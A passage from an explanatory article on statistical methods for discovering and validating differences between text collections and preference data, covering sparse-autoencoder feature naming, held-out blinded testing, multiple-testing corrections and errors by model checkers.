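S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

δ = (1 − min{precision, recall}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

The bound holds because the texts in which the feature is active and the texts that contain the concept share many members. If precision and recall are both 0.9, a tenth of each group lies outside the other. The shared texts contribute the same outcomes to both averages, so only the unshared tenth can make the averages differ. The difference is largest, at 0.1, when every unshared text in one group has an outcome of 1 and every unshared text in the other has an outcome of 0. The unshared texts also affect the averages for texts without the feature and without the concept, but much less, because those groups are usually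 far larger. The bound includes this second effect by dividing by the share of texts in which the feature or concept is absent.

Suppose a feature has a predictiveness of 0.30, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the named concept must have a predictiveness of at least 0.195. If they are both 0.7, δ is 0.3/0.95, or about 0.316, which is more than 0.30, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The lower bound reaches zero when the lower of precision and recall is 0.715.

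A precision of 0.7 may sound respectable, and one might suspect that the bound is just too pessimistic. But it can be reached. Here are 5,000 preference pairs, or 10,000 answers, in which precision and recall are both 0.7:

| Answers | Number | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| feature active, concept present | 350 | 243 |
| feature active, concept absent | 150 | 150 |
| feature inactive, concept present | 150 | 0 |
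| neither | 9,350 | 4,607 |

When the feature is active, 393 of 500 answers are preferred (79%), against 4,607 of 9,500 when it isn't (48%), which gives the gap of 0.30. But when the named concept is present, 243 of 500 answers are preferred (49%), against 4,757 of 9,500 when it is absent (50%). The feature is therefore a strong sign that people preferred an answer, but the concept it is named after is very slightly associated with answers they didn't prefer. Real data will seldom be this extreme, but the precision and recall figures don't rule it out.

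The inequality is also difficult to apply because it requires precision and recall across the whole collection, while HypotheSAEs measures fidelity on 100 strongly and 100 weakly active texts. Precision can differ greatly between the two when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts, and a checker finds the named concept in 90% of those and in 5% of all others. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, precision would be 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95. In the full collection, texts with both the feature and the concept would make up 4.5% of the total, and texts with only the concept would make up 4.75%, so precision would be only about 0.49.

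The inequality is best taken as an explanation of why the design can work, and the score as a way to choose between names. The score seems to work well for this. In an experiment on the restaurant reviews, the team wrote ten names for each of 20 features and compared the name with the highest F1 score to the one with the lowest. Together, the best names explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. One feature's best name, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10% of the variation on its own. Its worst name, about management trying to respond to a complaint, had no significant relation to the rating, though a person reading it would have had no reason to doubt it.

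To test whether a named claim was true, the team had a model look for the concept in texts set aside for testing, as the older systems do. The team used three datasets: pairs of news headlines labelled by which got more clicks, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the US Congress labelled by party. Each method produced 20 claims per dataset. A claim counted as significant if it still helped to predict the label in a regression that included all 20, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

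| Method | How it finds candidates | Significant claims (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE features, then names | 45 |
| NLParam | features of a network trained to predict the label, then names | 24 |
| BERTopic | clusters of similar texts, then names | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | a language model reads labelled examples | 20 |

This result is strong evidence of breadth, because a claim that repeats another tends to lose its significance in a shared regression. It is weaker evidence that the differences are large. One significant claim about Congress was that Republicans discuss economic growth more often, but the gap in outcomes was 0.01. Another was that their speeches more often contain "I ask unanimous consent". That gap was 0.30, but the phrase is parliamentary procedure and Republicans held the majority in those years, so we probably learn little from it about what they believed. HypoGeniC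 had the fewest significant claims overall but predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, using claims like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating.

The team also traced where predictive power was lost between the embeddings and the final claims. With the headlines, most of the loss came from the SAE, perhaps because about 14,000 headlines were too few to train a better one. With the reviews, it came from the naming step. With the speeches, naming caused no loss, but keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features did. A poor description can therefore have different causes, and a better naming model would fix only one of them.

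### Features of preference pairs

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to preference data. Its system, WIMHF, subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's and trains an SAE on the difference. An ordinary SAE would turn negative scores into zeros, so a zero could mean either that a feature was missing from both answers or that it was stronger in the second. WIMHF keeps the negative scores, so a positive score means that the first answer has more of the feature and a negative score means that the second does.

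The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. The team tried larger SAEs, but a smaller share of their features were both distinct and easy to name. On one dataset, 24 of 32 features were distinct and well named, compared with 72 of 128. Using only 32 features still limits what a description can contain, because the larger SAE had more usable features in total.

The SAE isn't given the labels, so its features show how the answers differ, regardless of which ones people preferred. The team calls these differences *measurable preferences*, because labels can't show whether people like politeness if both answers in every pair are polite. In two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators had the same instruction, to have conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and its features are largely about tone and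 whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment used one model to write four answers with deliberately different values, and its features are about content, such as whether an answer stresses tradition or technology.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's scores and describes how the two answers differ. WIMHF gets five candidate descriptions this way and tests each on 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. A smaller model reads each pair and records +1 if the description fits the first answer better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. The *fidelity* of a description is the correlation between these ratings and the feature's scores. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity if its correlation is statistically significant.

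That filter is easier to pass than it may sound. With 32 features, the usual threshold of p < 0.05 becomes 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, for each one. A correlation r over n pairs is tested with

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For n = 300, t has to reach about 3.19, which happens at r = 0.18. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other, so a description can enter the final list while explaining only about 3% of the variation in the feature it is meant to describe. The filter tests only whether a description is correlated with its feature, which is a much weaker requirement than describing it well.

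The figure of 3% makes the descriptions look worse than they are. The verdicts take only three values while the scores vary continuously, so even a perfect description wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. If the scores followed a bell curve and the smaller model always picked the right answer, the correlation would be about 0.80. If it picked the right answer 61% of the time, regardless of how strong the feature was, the correlation would be about 0.18. Fidelity averaged 0.33 across the seven datasets, which under the same assumptions corresponds to picking the right answer about 71% of the time. About 20 of the 32 features passed the filter, compared with about 13 when the team replaced the SAE with raw embedding dimensions, so the SAE makes features easier to name.

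Fidelity matters here because WIMHF measures what people prefer from the features' scores rather than their descriptions. It fits a regression that predicts the label from a feature's score, holding the difference in length constant, and reports how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning. On data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, the feature described as "refuses user's request" lowers that chance by 31 percentage points, and the one for Markdown formatting raises it by 19. Nobody counted refusals to get the first number, so if the description fits its feature loosely, the number may be well off for actual refusals. This matters for writing a rubric, which would use the description. The team did test 12 descriptions more directly, to compare them across datasets, by having a model apply each one to 10,000 pairs per dataset.

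Holding length constant also changes the question from what matters to what matters apart from length. In the invented data, users preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The adjusted description would correctly leave that out, but a reader who didn't know about the adjustment could conclude that length made no difference. Movva and colleagues note that the adjustment is optional, and that features resembling length appear when they remove it.

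Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier system that has a language model propose principles from individual pairs, groups similar ones and tests them. With ten claims per method on each of five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 claims were significant, against 28 of 50 for the older system. When the claims of both methods shared one regression, 34 of WIMHF's claims were significant, against 21 of the older system's. On one dataset about safety, the older system did better, with 8 significant claims against 4. Inverse Constitutional AI's claims tended to be broad, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and it missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. Each method found things that the other didn't, so there's a reasonable case for running both.

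The team also asked three outside researchers to rate 47 of WIMHF's predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 descriptions were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters judged whether they could understand and use each description, so a clear description of the wrong thing would have passed just as easily.

### A ready-made set of features

HypotheSAEs and WIMHF train a new SAE for every dataset. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses an existing one, which the company Goodfire trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs each text through Llama and uses the SAE to extract features from the model's activity. The SAE has 65,536 features, 61,521 of which come with a description. The texts don't have to be written by Llama, so the same features can describe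 any collection.

For each text, the method records each feature's highest score on any word or part of a word. It then calculates the share of texts in each dataset in which each feature is present, and subtracts one dataset's share from the other's. Because the labelled features work like a list of thousands of candidate predicates, a single pass over the texts tests all of them. Finally, language models write new descriptions for the 200 features with the largest differences, condense these into at most ten claims, and judge whether each claim is true of each text.

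The team used this method to compare the answers of Grok-4, a model from xAI, with those of nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the next-highest model, and invited the user to continue the conversation 46 points more often. As an example of clarifying an ambiguity, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket. The method also found a difference that few people would think to look for. LLaVA-Next, a model further trained to handle images, sometimes inserted stray words like "nobody" into its answers, 8.6 points more often than the model it was based on.

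The SAE found larger differences on average than two methods in which a language model reads pairs of answers and lists the differences, and it used between an eighth and a half as many tokens. It saves more tokens as the number of comparisons grows, because the features need computing only once. The SAE also led to more specific claims, such as "asking clarifying question", while the language models tended to produce broader ones, such as "flawed reasoning".

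Ready-made features come with descriptions based on other texts. When the team compared ordinary answers with answers in an "organized" tone, the top feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The label is related to the difference, but it isn't a natural description of this dataset. Writing new descriptions for the top 200 features reduces the problem. The condensing step can then introduce further errors, because the model that writes the final claims works from the descriptions, not the texts.

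It isn't settled whether features give better results than plain reading, though their advantage in cost looks more secure. Kempf and colleagues compared both kinds of method in 2026 and concluded that simple baselines built on language models are competitive. The two teams used different models, prompts and measures, and a method that finds larger differences doesn't necessarily find more interesting ones.

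Either way, someone has to decide how large a difference must be before it counts. In an earlier account of their work, Jiang and colleagues called a difference valid if the judge model found the property more than one percentage point more often in one dataset than in the other. With 1,000 answers from each model, that means at least 11 more answers. If two models have the same underlying rate of 50% for some property, and we treat their answers as independent, chance alone would put the model named in the claim more than a point ahead in roughly one comparison in three. (Using the same prompts for both models probably makes this somewhat rarer.) For a property with an underlying rate of 2%, it would happen about one time in 20. A claim that barely passes the threshold could easily fail on another 1,000 prompts, but the differences reported for Grok-4 are far too large to be due to this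 kind of chance variation.

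## Does a stated difference hold on examples the proposer never saw?

A proposer that reads only a sample can be misled by chance. In the invented chat-assistant data, where users preferred the shorter answer in 40% of pairs, about one sample of 20 pairs in eight points the wrong way. That figure comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance that users preferred the shorter answer in exactly k of n random pairs:

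P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of n. For 20 pairs, the chances for k = 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 are 0.071, 0.035, 0.015, 0.005 and 0.001, and the chances for larger k are tiny. The total is about 0.13, or one in eight. With 100 pairs, the total drops to 1.7%.

The proposer also selects which patterns to report, favoring those that stand out. If 100 properties have no bearing on what users prefer, and each appears in exactly one answer of every pair, then in a sample of 20 pairs about four of them will split 15 to 5 or more unevenly between preferred and rejected answers by chance. A proposer that reports the most striking patterns will pick those four, and a count over the same 20 pairs will confirm them.

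Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for finding a difference and testing it on the same data. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) warns against one form of this, using the same data to train a model to tell two groups apart and to test whether it can. The simplest remedy is to set aside some data before looking for differences and use them only for testing. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends the same split to social scientists who decide what to measure by exploring their texts.

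How much data to hold out is a matter of judgment. The 2023 D5 system held out half of every collection, while *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) suggests holding out as little as 15%, which leaves more for discovery. It also advises against repeating the process with the two parts swapped and pooling the results. This is a common way to avoid wasting data, but the two rounds probably wouldn't produce stable results at the sample sizes researchers usually have.

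### A blinded test, step by step

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that describes how a language model's answers change after the model is modified. Held-out testing is central to the pipeline.

The pipeline first groups prompts by meaning, so that each claim describes behaviour across many related prompts rather than an oddity of one. The team used three sets of prompts. Persona (statements about values and personality) already comes in 135 categories. The team sorted BOLD (unfinished sentences from Wikipedia) into 50 groups and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) into 15.

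Both versions of the model then answer the same prompts with the same settings. If they answered different prompts, a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

Next, the pipeline splits each group by prompt, so all the answers to one prompt go either to the proposer or to the test. This matters most for TruthfulQA. It has only 817 questions, so the team generated 20 to 100 answers to each. If the answers to a question had been split between the proposer and the test, the held-out answers would have closely resembled ones the proposer had already read.

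The proposer, GPT-5, reads 20 answers from each version and writes one claim of up to about 100 words. A cheaper model, the checker, is then given the claim and a single held-out answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the claim's description of the original model. The test is *blinded*, meaning the checker isn't told which version wrote the answer, because it could then give the right score without using the claim.

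The pipeline uses these ratings to calculate an *AUC*, the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. This extends the 2022 system's classification accuracy (CA) from yes-or-no verdicts to ratings, and 0.5 again means no better than guessing. A Mann–Whitney test then ranks all the answers by rating and calculates a *p-value*, the chance of a ranking at least this lopsided if the ratings had nothing to do with which version wrote the answer. The test uses only the order of the ratings, so the checker's scale doesn't have to match anyone else's.

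The test is one-sided, so it accepts a claim only if the difference runs in the stated direction. Some claims about the TruthfulQA answers stated the difference backwards. The checker could still use these claims to separate the two versions, but in reverse, so the AUC was below 0.5. A two-sided test could have accepted them.

### Testing many claims at once

If all 135 Persona claims were false, about seven would still have p-values below 0.05. In *Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025), a language model wrote over 23,000 hypotheses about how social groups use language, and about 2,300 had p-values below 0.025. Applying that threshold to each hypothesis separately would let through up to 575 false ones, a quarter of the number that passed.

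The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, as WIMHF does for its 32 features. This keeps the chance of accepting any false claim below 5%. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it to test whether two samples of text came from the same language model. The correction suits this test because one passing feature of the text is enough to conclude that the model has changed, so a single false alarm gives the wrong answer.

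A list of claims can tolerate an occasional error. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the claim at rank i out of m a limit of (i/m) × 5%. It then finds the last claim whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts that claim and every claim ranked above it. Here are ten invented p-values:

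| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030–0.050 |

Five claims pass with no correction, four with BH, and two with Bonferroni. If the third p-value had been 0.016, just over its limit, BH would still have accepted that claim, because the fourth p-value is within its own limit.

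The 5% is an average over many repetitions, so any one list can contain a larger share of false claims. A rubric of 20 criteria would contain about one false criterion on average.

### Three changes to a model

Pope and colleagues applied the pipeline to three modified models. The first was Llama 3.1 8B, which developers had trained on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (*reasoning distillation*). For the second, the team edited the weights of Llama 3 8B directly to change ten facts (*knowledge editing*). The third was Llama 2 7B, which developers had trained to forget Harry Potter (*unlearning*). The table gives averages over three runs.

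| Change | Prompts | Claims tested | Claims accepted | Mean AUC of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.588 |
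| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 |

The proposer wrote each of the 108 accepted claims about distillation from a different group of prompts. Many of them describe the same habit of reasoning step by step, so the claims cover fewer than 108 separate differences.

The knowledge-editing results are the most surprising. One of the ten edits changed the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard Persona test, which compares how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to each statement, had shown almost no change.

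### Is zero out of 135 a null result?

Pope and colleagues take the zero result for unlearning as evidence that the pipeline "does not hallucinate differences". This result is encouraging, but it isn't a true null test, because the two versions of the model differ. The same pair produced ten accepted claims on BOLD, mostly about the modified model leaving blanks and getting facts wrong.

The zero could therefore mean that the versions behave alike on Persona prompts, or that their differences are too small to detect. If no claim is true, an AUC based on N ratings varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N). Unlearning used 400 ratings per claim, so its standard error is 0.029. For BH to accept a single claim out of 135, that claim needs a p-value below 0.05/135, or about 0.0004, which requires an AUC of about 0.60. The accepted claims on BOLD averaged less than that. They passed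 because there were fewer claims to test and because BH relaxes its limit as more claims pass. A few equally weak differences on Persona could easily have gone unnoticed, but there can't have been many, since the AUC averaged 0.50 over all 135 claims.

A true null test would compare a model with itself. The team would generate two batches of answers from one model, label them as if they came from two, and run the whole pipeline, so that any accepted claim would be false by construction. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a comparison. (The team did run the opposite check, planting known personas in a model to see whether the pipeline found them.)

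One comparison of this kind wouldn't be enough either. A procedure that accepted a false claim in 30% of comparisons would still accept none in three comparisons about a third of the time.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how to properly check, for benchmark scores, how often a method reports differences that don't exist. For every test item, it randomly shuffles which model gets which scores, so every true gap between models is zero. It repeats this 200 times on each of four benchmarks. The method reported at least one difference in 5% to 7% of the repeats, close to the intended 5%.

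The same idea would work for preference data. An evaluator could flip a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as preferred, run the proposer and the tests on the relabeled data, and repeat. At the nine cents per claim that Pope and colleagues report, 200 repetitions with 135 claims each would cost about $2,400.

### How often do proposed claims fail?

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reported patterns are false when nobody runs such tests. They studied several systems that use one model to find patterns in another's behaviour, such as which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. The systems used their own criteria for which patterns were real. The team then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns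 were false, depending on the system.

Setting aside half of the queries for a separate test brought the rate down to around the team's target of 10%, but the systems made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same total number of queries. On some tasks the rate stayed above 10%, possibly because some claims were too loosely worded to test properly.

Madras and colleagues didn't use ordinary BH, because its guarantee doesn't cover every way in which claims can depend on one another. "Cites sources" and "includes links", for instance, will tend to pass or fail together when they are tested on the same answers. (This is less of a worry for Pope and colleagues, who test each claim on answers to its own group of prompts.) The alternative, e-BH, works with any kind of dependence. It replaces p-values with *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when a claim has no truth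 in it. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

E = 0.5 / √p

Basic e-BH accepts k claims out of m at a rate α if the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(k × α). For the ten invented claims at 5%, the largest would need to reach 200, or the second largest 100, and so on down to 20 for the tenth. The smallest p-value, 0.001, gives an e-value of 16, so basic e-BH accepts none of the four claims that BH accepts. Madras and colleagues used a strengthened version, and they also propose DISCO, which regains some of the lost discoveries by not fixing the number of claims in advance. Still, a guarantee that covers every case needs much more data per claim.

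Some of the D5 system's claims also failed when people tested them on held-out texts. The system produced 3,296 discoveries. Testing them all with crowdworkers would have cost too much, so Zhong and colleagues (2023) picked 21 by hand that were relevant, representative, easy for non-experts to judge and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Testing these cost about $1,500. The team reports that 13 of the 21 passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%.

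The count should be 12 under the standard rule. The thirteenth claim, that ABC headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, had a p-value of 0.070, above its limit of 0.062 (13/21 × 10%).

The result is weak evidence about the other 3,275 discoveries, because the team chose the 21 partly for their chances of passing. All 21 had already passed the system's automatic filter with p-values below 0.001, yet eight or nine failed when crowdworkers judged them on new texts. The 13 that the team kept had an average validity (V) of 0.29 according to the filter but only 0.12 according to the crowdworkers. Validity may have dropped because the texts were new, because people judged them instead of a model, or because a claim picked for its strong result tends to look weaker when someone measures it again.

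### One true clause can carry a false one

A claim that combines several properties can pass even if part of it is false. Suppose a proposer writes that preferred answers "cite sources and are warm", and a checker gives each answer one point for each property it has. If the two properties are independent, the combined claim has an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.60 for "cite sources" alone. With 400 held-out answers, the combined claim would pass a single test at the 5% level about 90% of the time. The false part, "are warm", would pass about 7% of the time on its own.

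Long claims are common in Pope and colleagues' pipeline because adding cues often helps the checker tell the versions apart. The team acknowledges that a claim can pass without every clause being accurate.

A weakly supported clause in an accepted claim can reach the final summary. One accepted claim about unlearning covers *Guitar Hero*, Western music biographies, legal gossip and K-pop, and also mentions that the modified model "introduces an offensive, threat-filled quote". The claim passed with an AUC of 0.572. At the end of the pipeline, GPT-5 summarises the common themes of all the accepted claims. Its summary for unlearning has a category called "Safety and self-regulation", with an entry stating that offensive or threatening content appears and citing only this claim. A reader could reasonably conclude that unlearning had made the model less safe, when the evidence was one quotation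 in the proposer's sample.

The pipeline doesn't test that closing summary, although it is the part most people would read. Pope and colleagues suggest testing it in future work, and their appendix shows why. They shortened some accepted claims by hand and had the checker score the short versions. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for a claim about narcissism and rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for one about human monitoring. Rewording a claim evidently changes its meaning, so the new wording needs its own test.

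The remedy for compound claims is to split them into clauses and test each one separately. This makes the correction for multiple tests slightly stricter. If each of the 135 claims had five clauses, there would be 675 tests, and the AUC that a lone true clause needs with 400 ratings would rise from about 0.60 to 0.61. Testing five clauses with 400 ratings each would cost about 16 cents, compared with about three cents for one. The same could be done for each theme in the summary.

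### Differences that reverse within subgroups

A claim can pass clause by clause and still be wrong for many of the prompts it seems to cover, because V is an average over all of them. The invented preference pairs might break down like this:

| Prompts | Pairs | Cites sources: preferred / rejected | V | Warm: preferred / rejected | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factual questions | 600 | 65% / 20% | +0.45 | 35% / 50% | −0.15 |
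| casual and creative requests | 400 | 2.5% / 20% | −0.175 | 75% / 50% | +0.25 |
| all | 1,000 | 40% / 20% | +0.20 | 51% / 50% | +0.01 |

The claim "Preferred answers cite sources more often" would easily pass a held-out test, but a rubric that rewarded sources everywhere would push the model the wrong way on the 40% of prompts where users don't want them, such as requests for a limerick. A test would probably reject a claim about warmth, because warmth looks irrelevant overall, even though users prefer warmer answers in one group of prompts and less warm answers in the other.

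Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so each type of prompt makes up the same share of the preferred answers as of the rejected ones. The overall V is therefore a weighted average of the V for each type, and it can't be positive if V is negative for every type. In collections without such pairing, a difference can vanish or reverse in every subgroup at once, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks in speeches to the US Congress. The topic itself isn't partisan, and talk of parks helps to predict a speaker's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

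Pope and colleagues partly test this by applying each accepted claim to answers from other groups of prompts. For distillation on Persona, the mean AUC fell only from 0.740 to 0.686. For the claim that the edited model turns entertainers into political figures, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.555, so the claim hardly applies outside the group where the proposer found it.

Xu and colleagues instead build subgroups into the search for claims. They change the regression step of HypotheSAEs so that researchers can name a *covariate*, a property such as topic or date that divides the texts into subgroups. One of their methods adds the product of each feature and the covariate to the regression:

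score = β·z + δ·c + γ·z·c

In the invented data, z could be a feature for citing sources, with c equal to 1 for factual questions and 0 for other requests. Citing sources has an effect of β + γ on factual questions and β on other requests, so the regression can find the feature even if these effects cancel overall. Their other method subtracts each subgroup's average from the features and labels, and gives small subgroups extra weight. This reveals differences that larger subgroups would hide, but it assumes that each difference has the same direction in every subgroup.

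The team tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that the right answers were known. When every difference reversed after 2011, the method with products scored 0.60 out of 1 for matching the right descriptions, the ordinary regression scored 0.48, and the subtraction method scored 0.45. When the relevant topics were rare instead, the subtraction method scored 0.73, the ordinary regression scored 0.39, and the method with products did no better than the ordinary regression. A language model that read sample texts with their subgroups marked scored 0.06. Researchers therefore need some idea of which of these problems they have before choosing a method.

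The evidence from real data is weaker. In transcripts of maths lessons, the team compared teachers who were better and worse at helping students with their mistakes, using classroom management as the covariate. The ordinary regression produced claims about enforcing compliance and collecting items, while the subtraction method found that teachers asked students to explain concepts to one another. Across this dataset and one of congressional speeches, experts rated the claims found only by the subtraction method as more helpful than those found only by the regression (3.1 versus 2.5 out of 5). However, there were only five such claims per method and two experts per dataset.

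Xu and colleagues say that reversals are rare in practice, citing a handbook on reviewing trials of medical and other interventions. Preferences about style may well reverse more often than the effects of a drug, since people want different things from an answer to a legal question and a birthday poem. The methods also can't identify which subgroups matter, so they help only if someone already suspects that the type of prompt makes a difference. Trying every possible division would make the estimates too imprecise. Splitting the 1,000 invented pairs into 20 subgroups would leave 50 in each, and the 20-point gap for sources would then have a margin of error of about 18 points.

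## Can the model that checks each example be trusted?

Testing a claim on held-out texts guards against patterns that arose by chance, but not against a checker that misreads the texts. The test measures the share of texts for which the checker answers yes. If the checker mistakes exclamation marks for warmth, testing on more texts won't correct the error.

### What errors do to a difference

A checker's *true-positive rate*, t, is the share of texts with the property that it recognises. Its *false-positive rate*, u, is the share of texts without the property in which it sees the property anyway. If the true share in collection A is a, the checker will report

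a′ = a·t + (1 − a)·u = u + a·(t − u)

The same goes for collection B. If t and u are the same in both collections, subtracting one share from the other removes the lone u:

V′ = a′ − b′ = (t − u) × V

Since t − u is never more than 1, the measured difference V′ can't be larger than the true one. In the invented chat-assistant data, 40% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones cite sources. A checker with t = 0.90 and u = 0.10 would mark 42% and 26% of them as citing sources, so V′ would be 0.16 instead of 0.20. With t = 0.60 and u = 0.40, V′ would be 0.04. Errors of this kind make true claims harder to confirm. They can't create a difference, and they can reverse one only if the checker is worse than guessing.

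Errors that differ between the collections can do both. When Zhong and colleagues hired crowdworkers to check the D5 system's claims, they warned the workers about the *halo effect*, in which a reader credits a text with one property because it has a related one. For example, "Really love the flight!!" doesn't mention breakfast, but a hasty reader may count it as praise for the breakfast.

Suppose that 5% of the reviews of each of two airlines praise the breakfast. Of the remaining reviews, 80% are favourable for airline A and 30% for airline B. A checker finds every real mention but also wrongly accepts one in five of the other favourable reviews. Its false-positive rate is then 16% for A and 6% for B, and it reports

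a′ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 20.2%

b′ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.7%

This difference of nearly 10 points comes entirely from the checker's errors. With 1,000 reviews of each airline, it would be almost six standard errors from zero, so the claim would easily pass a held-out test. More reviews would only make the result look stronger.

Preference data are prone to this kind of error because preferred and rejected answers usually differ in several ways at once. The error can also affect comparisons of models, such as those by Jiang and colleagues, whose reported differences rely on one judge model's counts. Their finding that Grok-4 invites further conversation 46 points more often than other models could hold even if the judge made many errors. But they also report that LLaVA-Next uses sarcastic language 5 points more often than the model it was based on, and a judge that misread one model's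 tone slightly more often than the other's could produce that difference by itself.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often checker errors change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, many of them about differences between groups. Even the strongest models led to a different conclusion from human labels in about 31% of cases. The models missed real differences more often than they invented false ones, as one would expect if most errors fell equally on both groups. But for 68% of the true differences, at least one of the team's combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, which equal errors would be very unlikely to cause. A model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion,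 probably because it doesn't show how the errors divide between the groups. These models are now old, so the rates are probably lower with newer ones.

### Why did D5's model report larger differences than people did?

In D5, Zhong and colleagues had both a model and crowdworkers judge the same claims. For the 13 claims the team kept, the order by the model's estimates (V′) was similar to the order by the crowdworkers' (V), with a rank correlation of 0.71. But V′ was higher than V for all 13 claims, and for the median claim it was 2.8 times V.

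| Claim | V′ (model) | V (crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| discusses coronavirus | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Selection probably explains little of the gap. D5 kept claims that scored well on the exploration half, and some high scores are partly luck. But the p-value for the claim about immigrants implies a standard error of only about 0.02 for its V′, so selection might have added a few hundredths, not 0.19. The team also chose these 13 claims because the crowdworkers' results were significant, which tends to inflate V as well and hide part of the gap.

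The gap also appears when claims are chosen at random. In a side experiment, a language model described small groups of texts, and a random sample of its claims averaged 0.22 when the checking model scored them and 0.07 when crowdworkers did.

A better candidate explanation is that the model's errors affected one collection more than the other. If the crowdworkers were right and the errors had fallen equally on both collections, V′ would have been smaller than V, not larger. The model might, for instance, have counted any complaint about an uncomfortable flight as a complaint about legroom, and the low-price airline in that comparison probably received more complaints about discomfort. It would take many such errors to raise the value from 0.16 to 0.38, which would be a little surprising for a model trained on 3,138 crowd ratings. The team doesn't report error rates for each collection, so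 we can't tell whether this explanation is right.

The crowdworkers may also have made V too small, since they are checkers too and the same formula applies to them. If they had always answered correctly but used only "likely yes" (0.75) and "likely no" (0.25), V would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times its true value. Careless answers would have shrunk it further.

This explanation fits the numbers well, since multiplying every V′ by 0.4 reproduces all 13 crowd estimates to within two standard errors. But for the factor to be that low, the raters would have to have hedged a lot or been very careless, even though they had passed a qualification test and their instructions encouraged firm answers. Selection therefore explains little of the gap, while cautious raters and an overgenerous model could each explain much of it. To separate those two causes, careful readers would have to relabel the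 texts on which the model and the crowd disagreed. D5's V′ is useful for ranking claims but not for measuring how large a difference is, and the crowdworkers' V may not give the true size either.

### How well do current models agree with people?

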